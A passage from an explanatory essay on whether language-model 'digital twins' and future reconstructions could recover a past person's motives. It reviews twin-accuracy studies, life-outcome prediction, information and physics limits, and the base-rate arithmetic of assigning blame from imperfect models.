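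They then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. The first is that twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no information about anyone (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it represented (0.252).

The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of a model that had only the person's demographics, with a gap of 0.132. The third distortion is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

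The fourth distortion concerns ideology. Twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more belief in their fairness, and more willingness to pay taxes for their healthcare than the answers of the people they represented. They also showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. The researchers call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality. Twins' answers showed knowledge that the people they represented lacked, and avoided some common errors of judgement. For instance, many people keep a preselected option. Twins did the same in a famous experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment.

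The last two distortions would be a problem for anyone judging Ruth. Her twin might draw on more information about research charities than she had in 2026. Peng and colleagues also found that correlations were lower on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and that twins seemed biased towards that answer. This could make a twin too generous when a fund asks for $500. But the twins in the money games tended to keep too much, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

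In the revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues tested whether richer records reduce such distortions. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person they modeled 61 percent of the time. When twins had the person's interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. The richer records also reduced seven of the eight measured distortions by 46 to 64 percent, but they did not reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality in the money games.

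### Scoring well without knowing anyone

A small example illustrates the gap between accuracy and correlation in Peng and colleagues' results. Suppose Ruth and a man called Leon answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Ruth | Leon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it to help people in need? | 94 | 86 | 90 |
| How willing are you to give to a charity that writes to you unasked? | 8 | 32 | 20 |

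A model with no information about either person answers 90 to the first question and 20 to the second for both. It is wrong by 4 points on the first and 12 on the second, an average error of 8 points, so its accuracy is 92 percent. It also gets each person's overall pattern right, because both give a much higher number on the first question than on the second. But its score would stay the same if someone swapped the names on the two sets of answers, because its predictions don't show which person cares more about helping people or which is less willing to answer a letter.

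Now suppose a second model captures how Ruth and Leon differ but misjudges where their answers fall on the scale. It predicts 74 for Ruth and 66 for Leon on the first question, then 28 and 52 on the second. Every prediction is off by 20 points, so its accuracy is only 80 percent. Yet it ranks Ruth and Leon correctly on both questions and gets the distance between them exactly right.

The first model would be better for estimating what the public thinks. The second would be more useful for judging Ruth because it has more *individual fidelity*, meaning that it reproduces what sets her answers apart from the average person's. Someone who knew that the second model used the scale badly could correct the error, but they couldn't correct the first model in the same way because its answers contain no information about Ruth.

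### Four parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, developed a way to measure individual fidelity separately. They call each question an *item* and divide every answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The *item mean* is the average person's answer to a question. The *person signal* is how far above or below average a person's answers tend to be. In the example, Ruth is 4 points above the item mean on helping people and 12 below it on answering letters, so her person signal is the average of the two, −4. The *person-by-item signal* is what remains of a person's difference from the item mean on each question after subtracting their person signal. Ruth's is +8 for helping people and −8 for answering letters. Ignoring noise, her answer on letters is the sum of the three parts, 20 − 4 − 8 = 8.

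*Noise* is the part of a person's answer that changes when they are asked the same question again. If Ruth answered 8 the first time and 12 a month later, some of her first answer must have been noise. A single answer can't show how much of it is noise, so Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500 that the same people had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. The table breaks down the variation in how far people's answers fall from the average answer to each question.

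| Part | Share of the variation | How much of it the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | None, since nothing could predict it |

Noise in people's answers accounts for less than two fifths of the variation, so human inconsistency does not fully explain the twins' poor results. The rest of the variation is stable, and nearly all of that is specific to the question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, and they missed the remainder only because they contained noise too.

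Overall, the twins' predictions accounted for 5.28 percent of the variation, while a perfect predictor could have accounted for 61.2 percent. The twins' figure ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 percent across four datasets, including Peng and colleagues' studies. Their predictions did contain some real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues scored the twins in Peng's studies against the wrong people, the figure fell from 4.44 percent to less than 0.04 percent.

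Even so, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. When Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced Twin-2K-500, they reported that their twins reached about 88 percent of test-retest accuracy. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation and got 89.0 percent for the twins and 92.6 percent for the average answer. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that applied such predictions, only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six included the average answer as a baseline.

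Ruth's reply to the letter depends heavily on the person-by-item signal. A description of her as warm, careful with money and fairly trusting might predict how she generally differs from other people, but whether she would refuse this fund also depends on what she thinks of research charities, unsolicited letters and the cause.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement between Park and Peng comes from how they calculate correlations. Park and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.86 for personality, while Peng and colleagues report an average of 0.197 in their studies. Park's team calculates the correlation within each participant, across the five traits. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which traits most people score highly on, just as the first model in the example correctly predicted that both people would rate the first question higher. Park's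 twins reached 0.73 with only demographic facts, even though their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score. Peng's team compares different people on the same question, so predicting the average answer doesn't help.

The calculation can't explain everything, because the interviews also raised Park's exact-match accuracy to ten points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The General Social Survey asks mostly about a person's circumstances and settled attitudes, and a two-hour interview about someone's life covers much of the same ground. When the model also had survey answers, some were to questions closely related to the one it had to predict. For example, it might be given a participant's view of sex between young teenagers when predicting their view of sex before marriage.

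Many of Peng's questions covered topics that the earlier records barely touched. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a lot. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percent of the variation, out of about 56 percent available. On 29 questions about other subjects, they recovered 0.4 percent out of about 50. People answered the second group of questions nearly as consistently as the first, but the twins predicted almost none of the differences between people's answers.

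Models may also predict answers to old questions more accurately than answers to new ones. Decades of results from the General Social Survey are public, and a language model may have been trained on many of them. It could have learned from them which answers tend to go together, though not what a particular participant in Park's study said in 2024. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about both of the earlier twin studies, since each relied on well-known surveys and experiments.

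Using a better language model seems to make less difference to accuracy. Park's interview twins got 68.85 percent of answers right with GPT-4o and 69.4 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, although the second figure leaves out the 27 overlapping questions. When Peng's studies used the same records with each model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro captured less of what set individuals apart than GPT-4.1 did. Peng's and Ahn's comparisons didn't include Opus 5.5, so a newer model might still do better on unfamiliar questions.

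The studies are compatible if twins are good at predicting answers to questions close to what a person has already said, but poor at predicting responses to something new. If so, the subject of Ruth's records would matter more than their quantity. Her replies to three other appeals could help the system more than several hundred answers about her personality.

### Missing information or poor use of it?

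If the records don't contain what would distinguish one person from another, better models won't help. Ahn and colleagues tested for this with *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that gives each fact in a record a weight and adds up the results. For each question, they set the weights using some participants' records and answers, then predicted other participants' answers from their records.

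Ridge regression accounted for 15.35 percent of the variation in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 percent for the twins. In Peng's studies it accounted for 9.00 percent, compared with 4.44 percent for the twins. The same records therefore contained two or three times as much information about individuals as the language models extracted from them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression was fitted to hundreds of other people's answers to the same question and the twins were not, but it does show that part of the shortfall comes from the models.

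The records account for another part, since 15.35 percent is still far below the 61.2 percent that was stable. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with *XGBoost*, a method that combines many small decision trees. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, its predictions for other people had an average correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. That makes the twins useful when nobody has asked the question before, but the results also suggest that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and finances leave out much of what determines a person's response to something specific.

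This suggests that if records survived of the letter's other recipients and their responses, a statistical model built from those records might predict Ruth's refusal better than a twin built from her interview.

Further training on human answers has had mixed results. It gave Park's team its best accuracy on the General Social Survey, but that model had learned from other answers in the same study. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained on Twin-2K-500 data, and both recovered less of the person-by-item signal than they had before training. In Peng's studies, that signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variation, while the spread of the model's answers grew from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. The twins differed from each other nearly as much as real people do, but they matched the particular people they modeled less well than before.

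A third model was trained on 170 social science experiments. It accounted for 7.57 percent of the variation in those experiments but only 0.73 percent in 40 others. An untrained model accounted for 1.77 percent in the same 40.

### The newest checks

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, ask when a researcher who can afford to survey only some of the people in a study could use twins to fill in for the rest. This works only if the twins contain information about which people differ from the average.

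In September 2026, researchers reported on digital twins in 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about individual differences. Many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the participants' records, so the researchers added a more favourable test, to which a person's party is directly relevant, about how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. Newer models and richer records improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study would need.

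Most of what survives of Ruth is messages, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar record. The researchers gave language models each person's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with the person's real scores and with the same models' answers without any posts.

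Giving the models a person's posts did not consistently help, and longer samples did not steadily reduce the errors. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. At the extremes, they often gave scores close to the centre, or did well at one end and badly at the other. They could therefore score an unusually hostile or unusually kind person as ordinary, which is a serious fault when judging character. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 was the best at turning them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least for GPT-4, much of the difficulty seems to be working out what a person is like from ordinary writing. The study, from November 2026, used models now several generations old (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral), and current ones may do better.

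Records of behaviour may prove more useful than posts or interviews. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model used a log of a person's everyday computer activity to predict what they did later, with good accuracy and realistic estimates of its uncertainty. They suggest testing whether adding such records to interviews improves predictions of choices about money.

### From survey answers to past choices

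None of these studies asked a twin to reconstruct an important past decision. Most of the tests concern attitudes, personality or imagined situations. The money games involve real choices, but participants could earn a bonus of at most $10 and knew they were in a study. Ruth was deciding about $500 of her own money, in a busy week, with no researcher watching.

Researchers could run a closer test with living people. They could recruit people who had received a charity's appeal some years earlier and, with their consent, collect their messages and purchases. They would delete the reply to the appeal and everything that followed from it, then have the twin predict whether the person gave. To succeed, the twin would have to beat a simple forecast based on how other recipients responded and identify some of the people who did something unusual.

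Motives would be harder to test, and none of the five studies scored twins on them. Correctly predicting people's choices would not show that a twin had their motives right, because of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Researchers could ask participants why they gave or refused and compare their explanations with the twin's, but a match would show only that the twin could predict what people say about their reasons.

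## How much of a past person could a far more capable system recover?

Digital twins miss most of what distinguishes one person from another, partly because language models make poor use of the records. A far more capable system could therefore learn more from Ruth's archive, but no system, however capable, could recover facts that left no trace in it.

Information theory makes this limit precise. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let M be Ruth's motive, R her records and V the system's verdict, and let I(A; B) be the number of bits that knowing A reveals, on average, about B. If the system can learn about Ruth only through her records, then

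I(M; V) ≤ I(M; R)

This is the *data processing inequality*, and it holds for any method and any amount of computing power. The system can use general knowledge of psychology to interpret the records, but its verdict can't carry more information about her motive than the records contain when read with that knowledge.

### A lifetime of behaviour in two gigabytes

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. They count the actions a person could have taken in a given time and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar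 rate. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and a recent record holder identified the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds.

If Ruth is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 80 years, her lifetime's output is

16 hours × 3,600 seconds × 365 days × 80 years × 10 bits ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits

or about 2 gigabytes. This is probably too high, because it assumes that she works at full speed whenever she is awake, and Zheng and Meister think people need 10 bits a second only in the most demanding situations. The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. One bit per character is right for a reader who knows English, but someone who also knew Ruth's habits would find her messages more predictable and learn less from each one.

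The amount that survives varies greatly from person to person. Participants in Park and colleagues' interviews each said about 6,500 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 4 kilobytes, or two millionths of a lifetime's output. If Ruth wrote 1,000 words a day for 60 years and every message survived, they would contain about 14 megabytes, less than 1 percent of that output. Photographs and video take up far more space, but most of a video file records light and sound rather than anything Ruth chose to do.

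Zheng and Meister also estimate how much a brain could store. For an upper limit, they multiply the number of *synapses*, the connections between brain cells, by the information needed to specify the strength of each one. They get a much lower figure by estimating how much information could enter the brain through genes or the senses.

| | Approximate information |
|---|---|
| A two-hour interview | 4 kilobytes |
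| 1,000 written words a day for 60 years | 14 megabytes |
| The human genome | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Everything a person does in 80 years | 2 gigabytes |
| Everything a person could learn in 100 years without sleeping | Under 4 gigabytes |
| The strengths of all the synapses in a brain | 50 terabytes |

Researchers disagree about the 10-bit figure. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), from Case Western Reserve University, reports that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), he and a colleague, Pruszynski, have since argued that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

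The rate also depends on which differences in behaviour count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for speech when researchers count its sounds, but about 13 when they count its words. At 39 bits a second, Ruth's lifetime output would be about 8 gigabytes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the typist's 10 bits leave out how hard she strikes the keys, because that doesn't change the text. A judge might care about such details. If Ruth hammered out her refusal in a temper, or hesitated for a minute before sending it, that would be evidence of her motive, but it wouldn't appear in her message.

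The 50-terabyte figure is based on the assumption that synapses store memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, collects evidence against this. In the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, the spines that carry many synapses are mostly replaced every two weeks, though memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook suggests that gene activity in the cell nucleus may store long-term memories, and describes part of this proposal as speculation. If he is right, even a perfect map of someone's synapses could leave out much of what that person remembered.

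### A complete record would still fit many minds

A lifetime's output of 2 gigabytes isn't much smaller than the 5 gigabytes or so that Zheng and Meister think a brain ever needs to represent, but a complete record of what Ruth did could still leave out much of what was in her mind. People don't steadily read out their memories. Ruth may have typed the same greeting thousands of times and never mentioned a worry she had every day.

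Suppose ten considerations could each have influenced Ruth's reply to the fund, such as her rent, the tone of the letter or a news story about charity fraud. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit on average, which would cut the possibilities to about 512. Ruth declined, which provides even less information. If 95 of every 100 recipients declined, a refusal provides log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. A donation would provide about 4.3 bits, so the system could learn far more about one of the few donors than about Ruth.

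A record also covers only the situations Ruth faced, so two minds that differ only in how they would answer a request her friend never made could leave identical records. Even a record of what she would have done in every situation would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's competing accounts of what she wanted.

### What thousands of facts about a life can predict

People leave many kinds of evidence besides messages, and researchers have tested how well it predicts what happens to them. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had surveyed their families, teachers and caregivers five times and tested the children's cognitive development, which produced 12,942 pieces of information, or *features*.

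The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, and whether the family faced eviction or the main caregiver lost a job or took job training. The organisers gave them the results for 2,121 children to learn from and kept back the results for another 1,591 to score the predictions. The score was

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

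A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average every time. The best model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child.

In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) used the 1940 census answers of 121,000 American men born in 1910, including their education, income, occupation and marital status, to try to predict how long each would live. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. But the best model explained just 1.3 percent of the variation in age at death, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, so even large differences between groups were little help in predicting how long a particular man would live.

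| Outcome | Information available to the model | Best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status in midlife | About 4,000 features | 0.5 |
| Family's material hardship when the child is 15 | 12,942 features from birth to age 9 | 0.23 |
| Child's grades at 15 | The same | 0.19 |
| Main caregiver's loss of a job | The same | 0.03 |
| Age at death of men born in 1910 | Census answers at age 29 or 30 | 0.013 |

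These scores come from different datasets and methods, so small differences between them mean little. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* adds that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes, because some can be much more common than others. In the Challenge's training data, 21 percent of caregivers had lost a job, while 6 percent of families had faced eviction.

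Denmark's national registers offer a much larger dataset. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), by Savcisens and colleagues, describes life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It draws on a decade of records on the health, work, wealth and location of millions of people. The model predicted early deaths and aspects of personality better than competing methods trained on the same data, so better methods can extract more from existing records.

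The improvement still left a lot unexplained. Breen and Seltzer report that life2vec's predictions of which people aged 30 to 60 would die within four years scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's inputs included each person's age, which helps a great deal in predicting death.

### Why the errors persisted

To find out what the models in the Challenge had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. They divide the average squared error of any model into two parts:

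prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* arises because people who look identical in the data can have different outcomes. *Learning error* arises when a model fails to find the right average for such people. Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2 and the other has 4. The best prediction from those records is 3 for both, which gives an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. A more capable system could eliminate that 0.25, but it would need more information about the children to get the error below 1.

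The interviews revealed several causes of irreducible error. The data used for the prediction ended when a girl called Bella was nine. Her father later died, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles was doing well at an online school until he moved his lessons to the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. It recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

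Other causes existed before the predictions but were missing from the data. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her attend a better school. Her average was 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. In another case, the survey asked about the right thing, but its answer options weren't precise enough. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

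These explanations are plausible, but families can usually think of a reason for a surprising result once they know it. Other children also lost parents or fought with them, and some probably did well. The interviews identify possible causes but don't measure how much of the total error each produced.

Learning error would be large even if the surveys had missed nothing. 12,942 yes-or-no features have 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert chose the 1,000 most promising features and let them interact only in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children. In an earlier working paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg and colleagues explain why more data doesn't always help. Adding people reduces learning error but not irreducible error.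 Adding features reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there are more combinations to learn.

A far more capable system might overcome much of this second difficulty by knowing more about how people work before it sees the data. It could also find useful features in records that look uninformative. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and found that language models could predict cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The essays already contained this information, but researchers needed a better method to extract it.

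### What changes when the system looks back

Ruth's judge has an advantage over the teams in the Challenge because it is reconstructing past events rather than forecasting future ones. Bella's father died after the period covered by the data, but anyone reconstructing her life decades later could find a record of his death. Ruth's judge can likewise use everything in her archive up to the moment she replied and, for some purposes, what came afterwards. If her boiler broke the day after the letter arrived, the repair bill is among her purchases.

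Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the evidence comes very shortly before the outcome, or when the same person's earlier behaviour predicts it well. Both could apply to Ruth if her messages from that week survive and she had answered similar appeals before. In that case, the poor results for grades and lifespans overstate the task's difficulty.

Looking back doesn't help with causes nobody recorded. Charles's mother could explain what happened in the basement because she was alive when the researchers called. A century later, his school's records might show only a bad term followed by better ones, a pattern that would also fit an illness, a bereavement or a difficult teacher. To the judge, such events would look like chance, even though each had an ordinary cause. If the system could recover every physical detail of that year, much of this apparent chance might disappear.

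### Could physics bring back what the records lost?

Some advocates of *ancestor simulation*, the detailed recreation of past people on a computer, think that nothing is ever lost. They point out that the basic laws of physics conserve information, so the exact state of an isolated system now determines its exact state at any earlier time. Burning a letter destroys the writing, but the exact motions of the ash, smoke and light still depend on what was written. Someone who knew all of those motions could, in principle, calculate backwards and recover the letter, and the same would be true of a brain after cremation.

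The most ambitious proposals involve taking the whole Earth apart, recording the state of its particles and calculating backwards on an enormous quantum computer. This depends on the basic laws of physics being reversible, though advocates sometimes cite the second law of thermodynamics instead. The second law describes why the plan is so difficult. As energy spreads out, information about the past spreads with it, into relationships among so many particles that nobody can read it.

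Some of those particles are already out of reach. Light that bounced off Ruth in 2026 and escaped into space will be 100 light years away in 2126, and nothing can catch up with it. The Earth also constantly radiates heat into space. Advocates have proposed ways to fill in the hydrogen and helium that leak from the atmosphere, but that radiation carries away information too. A reverse calculation that used only the matter left on Earth would be missing part of its input.

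The calculation would also be extremely sensitive to small errors. *As good as it gets* describes *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, and gives this as the reason nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Because the basic laws work in both directions, errors also grow when someone calculates backwards. If an error doubled every day, it would grow by a factor of 2³⁶⁵²⁵ over a century, which is roughly a 1 followed by 11,000 zeros. To work out where something was in 2026 to within a centimetre, operators a century later would have to measure its present position that many times more precisely. An atom is only about 100 million times smaller than a centimetre. The daily doubling is an illustration, but even a rate a hundred times slower would need measurements precise to far less than the width of an atom.

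Measuring less precisely and relying on the details to average out doesn't solve the problem. A cup of tea now at room temperature could have started at 80 degrees or 90, and only the exact motions of an enormous number of molecules in the tea and the room would distinguish the two cases.

Computing power is less clearly an obstacle. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. Some general methods for reversing a quantum system need at least as many steps as the system has distinct possible states, and a system of just 400 two-state particles has more than 10¹²⁰. If the operators know the laws that govern the system, a quantum computer could in principle run it backwards in far fewer steps, but they would still need the exact final state as input, including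 the part carried away by light.

On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a measurement has one random result and the alternatives vanish, so the laws of physics aren't fully reversible. On the many-worlds interpretation, every result happens in a separate branch of the universe, and information is conserved across all the branches together. But the operators could reach only their own branch, so exact reversal might require information they can't observe.

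Some traces of Ruth's life are more durable than others. Written and digital records resist small disturbances, because ink stays where a pen left it and computers can correct errors in stored files. Scholars have read words inside papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79. A future system could probably recover damaged letters and deleted files that look unrecoverable today. This would add to Ruth's archive, but only where a surviving object had kept the information in a stable form. A thought that Ruth had in her kitchen and didn't mention to anyone may never have left a stable record.

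### Quantum states and the living brain

A future system could scan a living person's brain directly instead of reconstructing the person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored whether physics might prevent such a scan from capturing everything relevant to a choice. His argument relies on the *no-cloning theorem*, which rules out any machine that can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

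The proof uses the *overlap* between two quantum states, which is 0 if a measurement can always distinguish them and 1 if they are identical. The laws of quantum mechanics keep this overlap constant as an isolated system changes. A copying machine starts with one example of a state and ends with two. If it could copy two states with overlap s, the results would have overlap s × s. Because the overlap can't change, s × s must equal s, which is true only when s is 0 or 1. The machine therefore can't copy both of two states that are partly alike.

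Aaronson's argument requires that a single microscopic event, such as whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opens, can affect whether the neuron fires, and that this effect can grow until it changes a decision. The brain need not be a quantum computer. Aaronson also suggested that some of the relevant quantum states might date back to the early universe and never have been measured. A predictor might then be unable to give even reliable probabilities for the decision. He offered this account of the brain as a possibility that future science could rule out.

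However, neurons may be insensitive to such details. A neuron has many channels, and a decision involves many neurons, so one channel will usually have little effect on the outcome. Zheng and Meister review evidence that individual neurons are surprisingly precise. For example, a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. They add that some of what researchers have called noise in the brain may be a reliable response to something outside the experimenter's control, such as an itch. If so, some apparently random behaviour has causes that a coarser scan could capture. Even if neurons are precise most of the time, a tiny event could still occasionally tip a close decision.

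How much quantum detail matters probably depends on the decision. If Ruth had firmly decided years earlier never to give to strangers, a slightly different brain state would have led to the same reply. If she was wavering, a scan that missed the smallest details might show only that she was 60 percent likely to refuse. Her actual refusal is on record either way, so the missing details would matter most for working out what she would have done in other circumstances.

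None of this affects the system of 2126 directly, because it has no brain to scan, only Ruth's records.

### One Ruth or many people who fit

A powerful enough system could construct a detailed mind that fits everything in Ruth's archive, but many other minds would fit it too. A judge first needs to know whether the reconstruction thinks as Ruth did, which is a separate question from whether even a perfect reconstruction would be Ruth herself.

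An honest method would construct many candidate minds and compare them. Suppose the system creates 1,000, sampling more probable minds more often, and then checks what they have in common. It finds that 820 distrusted the charity, which matches the 82 percent obtained by combining Ruth's three acts with her explanation in the interview. All of these figures are invented.

| Question about Ruth | Candidates for whom the answer is yes |
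|---|---|
| Did she decline the letter? | 1,000 |
| Did she distrust the charity? | 820 |
| Would she have given if a friend had asked? | 540 |
| Was she thinking of her father as she read it? | 30 |

The system doesn't need to identify the real Ruth to answer the first question, because all the candidates agree. It can give a probability for her distrust of the charity if it makes sound assumptions about which minds are likely. It can infer almost nothing about what she would have done for a friend. A more capable system could consider more candidates and make better assumptions, and newly discovered records would rule some candidates out. If the remaining candidates disagreed, more computing power would only let the system measure their disagreement more accurately.

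Running just one candidate would hide this uncertainty. If the operators asked her why she had refused, she could sincerely describe the evening, the letter and her doubts about the charity. But the system would have invented any details that weren't in the archive, so her testimony about them would be no more reliable than the system's guesses.

Some advocates of ancestor simulation would settle for the most likely past that fits the evidence. This can be systematically wrong about a person. Suppose Ruth made 100 unrecorded choices in her life, each with a 90 percent chance that she acted in her usual way. The most likely sequence has her acting in her usual way all 100 times, but the chance that this happened is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, she would have acted out of character ten times. If she did so on the evening she read the fund's letter, the reconstruction would have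 her refusing for her usual reasons when she actually had different ones.

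## How accurate must a model be before it can support blame?

Any reconstruction of Ruth will get some of her choices wrong, so a judge who relies on one has to decide how much error is acceptable when assigning blame. Suppose the system of 2126 accuses Ruth of malice, claiming she refused because she wanted the research to fail. If it tests such charges with a model that is right nine times out of ten, most of the people it condemns could still be innocent.

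### When most of the condemned are innocent

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who refused the letter, 200 (2 percent) acted from malice. The model correctly classifies 90 percent of the malicious people and 90 percent of the others. It therefore classifies 180 of the 200 malicious people as malicious, but also 980 of the 9,800 who had other reasons. Only 180 of these 1,160 people, or about 16 percent, acted from malice. If Ruth is among the 1,160 and the judge knows nothing else about her, she probably did not act from malice.

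The 2 percent is the *base rate*, or how common malice is among refusers before considering evidence about a particular person. The same arithmetic applies in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a defendant whose blood matches blood from a crime scene, where 5 percent of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If he had a 1 percent chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to only about 17 percent, not the 95 percent one might get by subtracting 5 from 100.

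If the model has accuracy *a* for both groups and the base rate is *b*, the guilty share of the people it condemns is

ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

| Accuracy for both groups | 0.1% acted from malice | 2% did | 10% did | 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 9% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

When malice is rare, the accuracy of a model's condemnations depends mostly on how often it condemns innocent people. A model that caught all 200 malicious refusers but also condemned a tenth of the others would be right about only 17 percent of the people it condemned. One that caught half of the malicious refusers but condemned only 1 percent of the others would be right about roughly half of the people it condemned.

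The probability of guilt a judge should require before condemning someone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If condemning an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to condemn a guilty one, condemning does less harm on average only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If 2 percent of the people being judged are guilty, a model's guilty verdict reaches that threshold only if the model is right about roughly 99.8 percent of the guilty and the same share of the innocent.

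More evidence can make up for a weak model. If a second model with 90 percent accuracy also attributed malice to Ruth, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the probability of malice would rise from 16 to 62 percent. But two models built from the same archive would probably share many mistakes. Treating their results as independent would repeat an error made in the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. A paediatrician put the chance of one such death from natural causes at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. This ignored the possibility that genes or surroundings had made both deaths more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict.

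The judge also has to choose a base rate for malice. Perhaps 2 percent of all refusers acted from malice, but 10 percent of those who had once complained to the fund did, and only 0.5 percent of those who gave to another charity that month. Ruth could belong to all three groups, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*. The model's accuracy is just as hard to establish, since the studies of digital twins did not score them on motives.

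### A 99 percent chance of guilt

Many lawyers and philosophers think a judge could still lack the right kind of evidence even if better models and more evidence raised the probability of guilt to 99 percent. In Charles Nesson's 1979 example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people who consider the case think a court should not convict him on that basis. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and named it the Wells effect, after a 1992 study.

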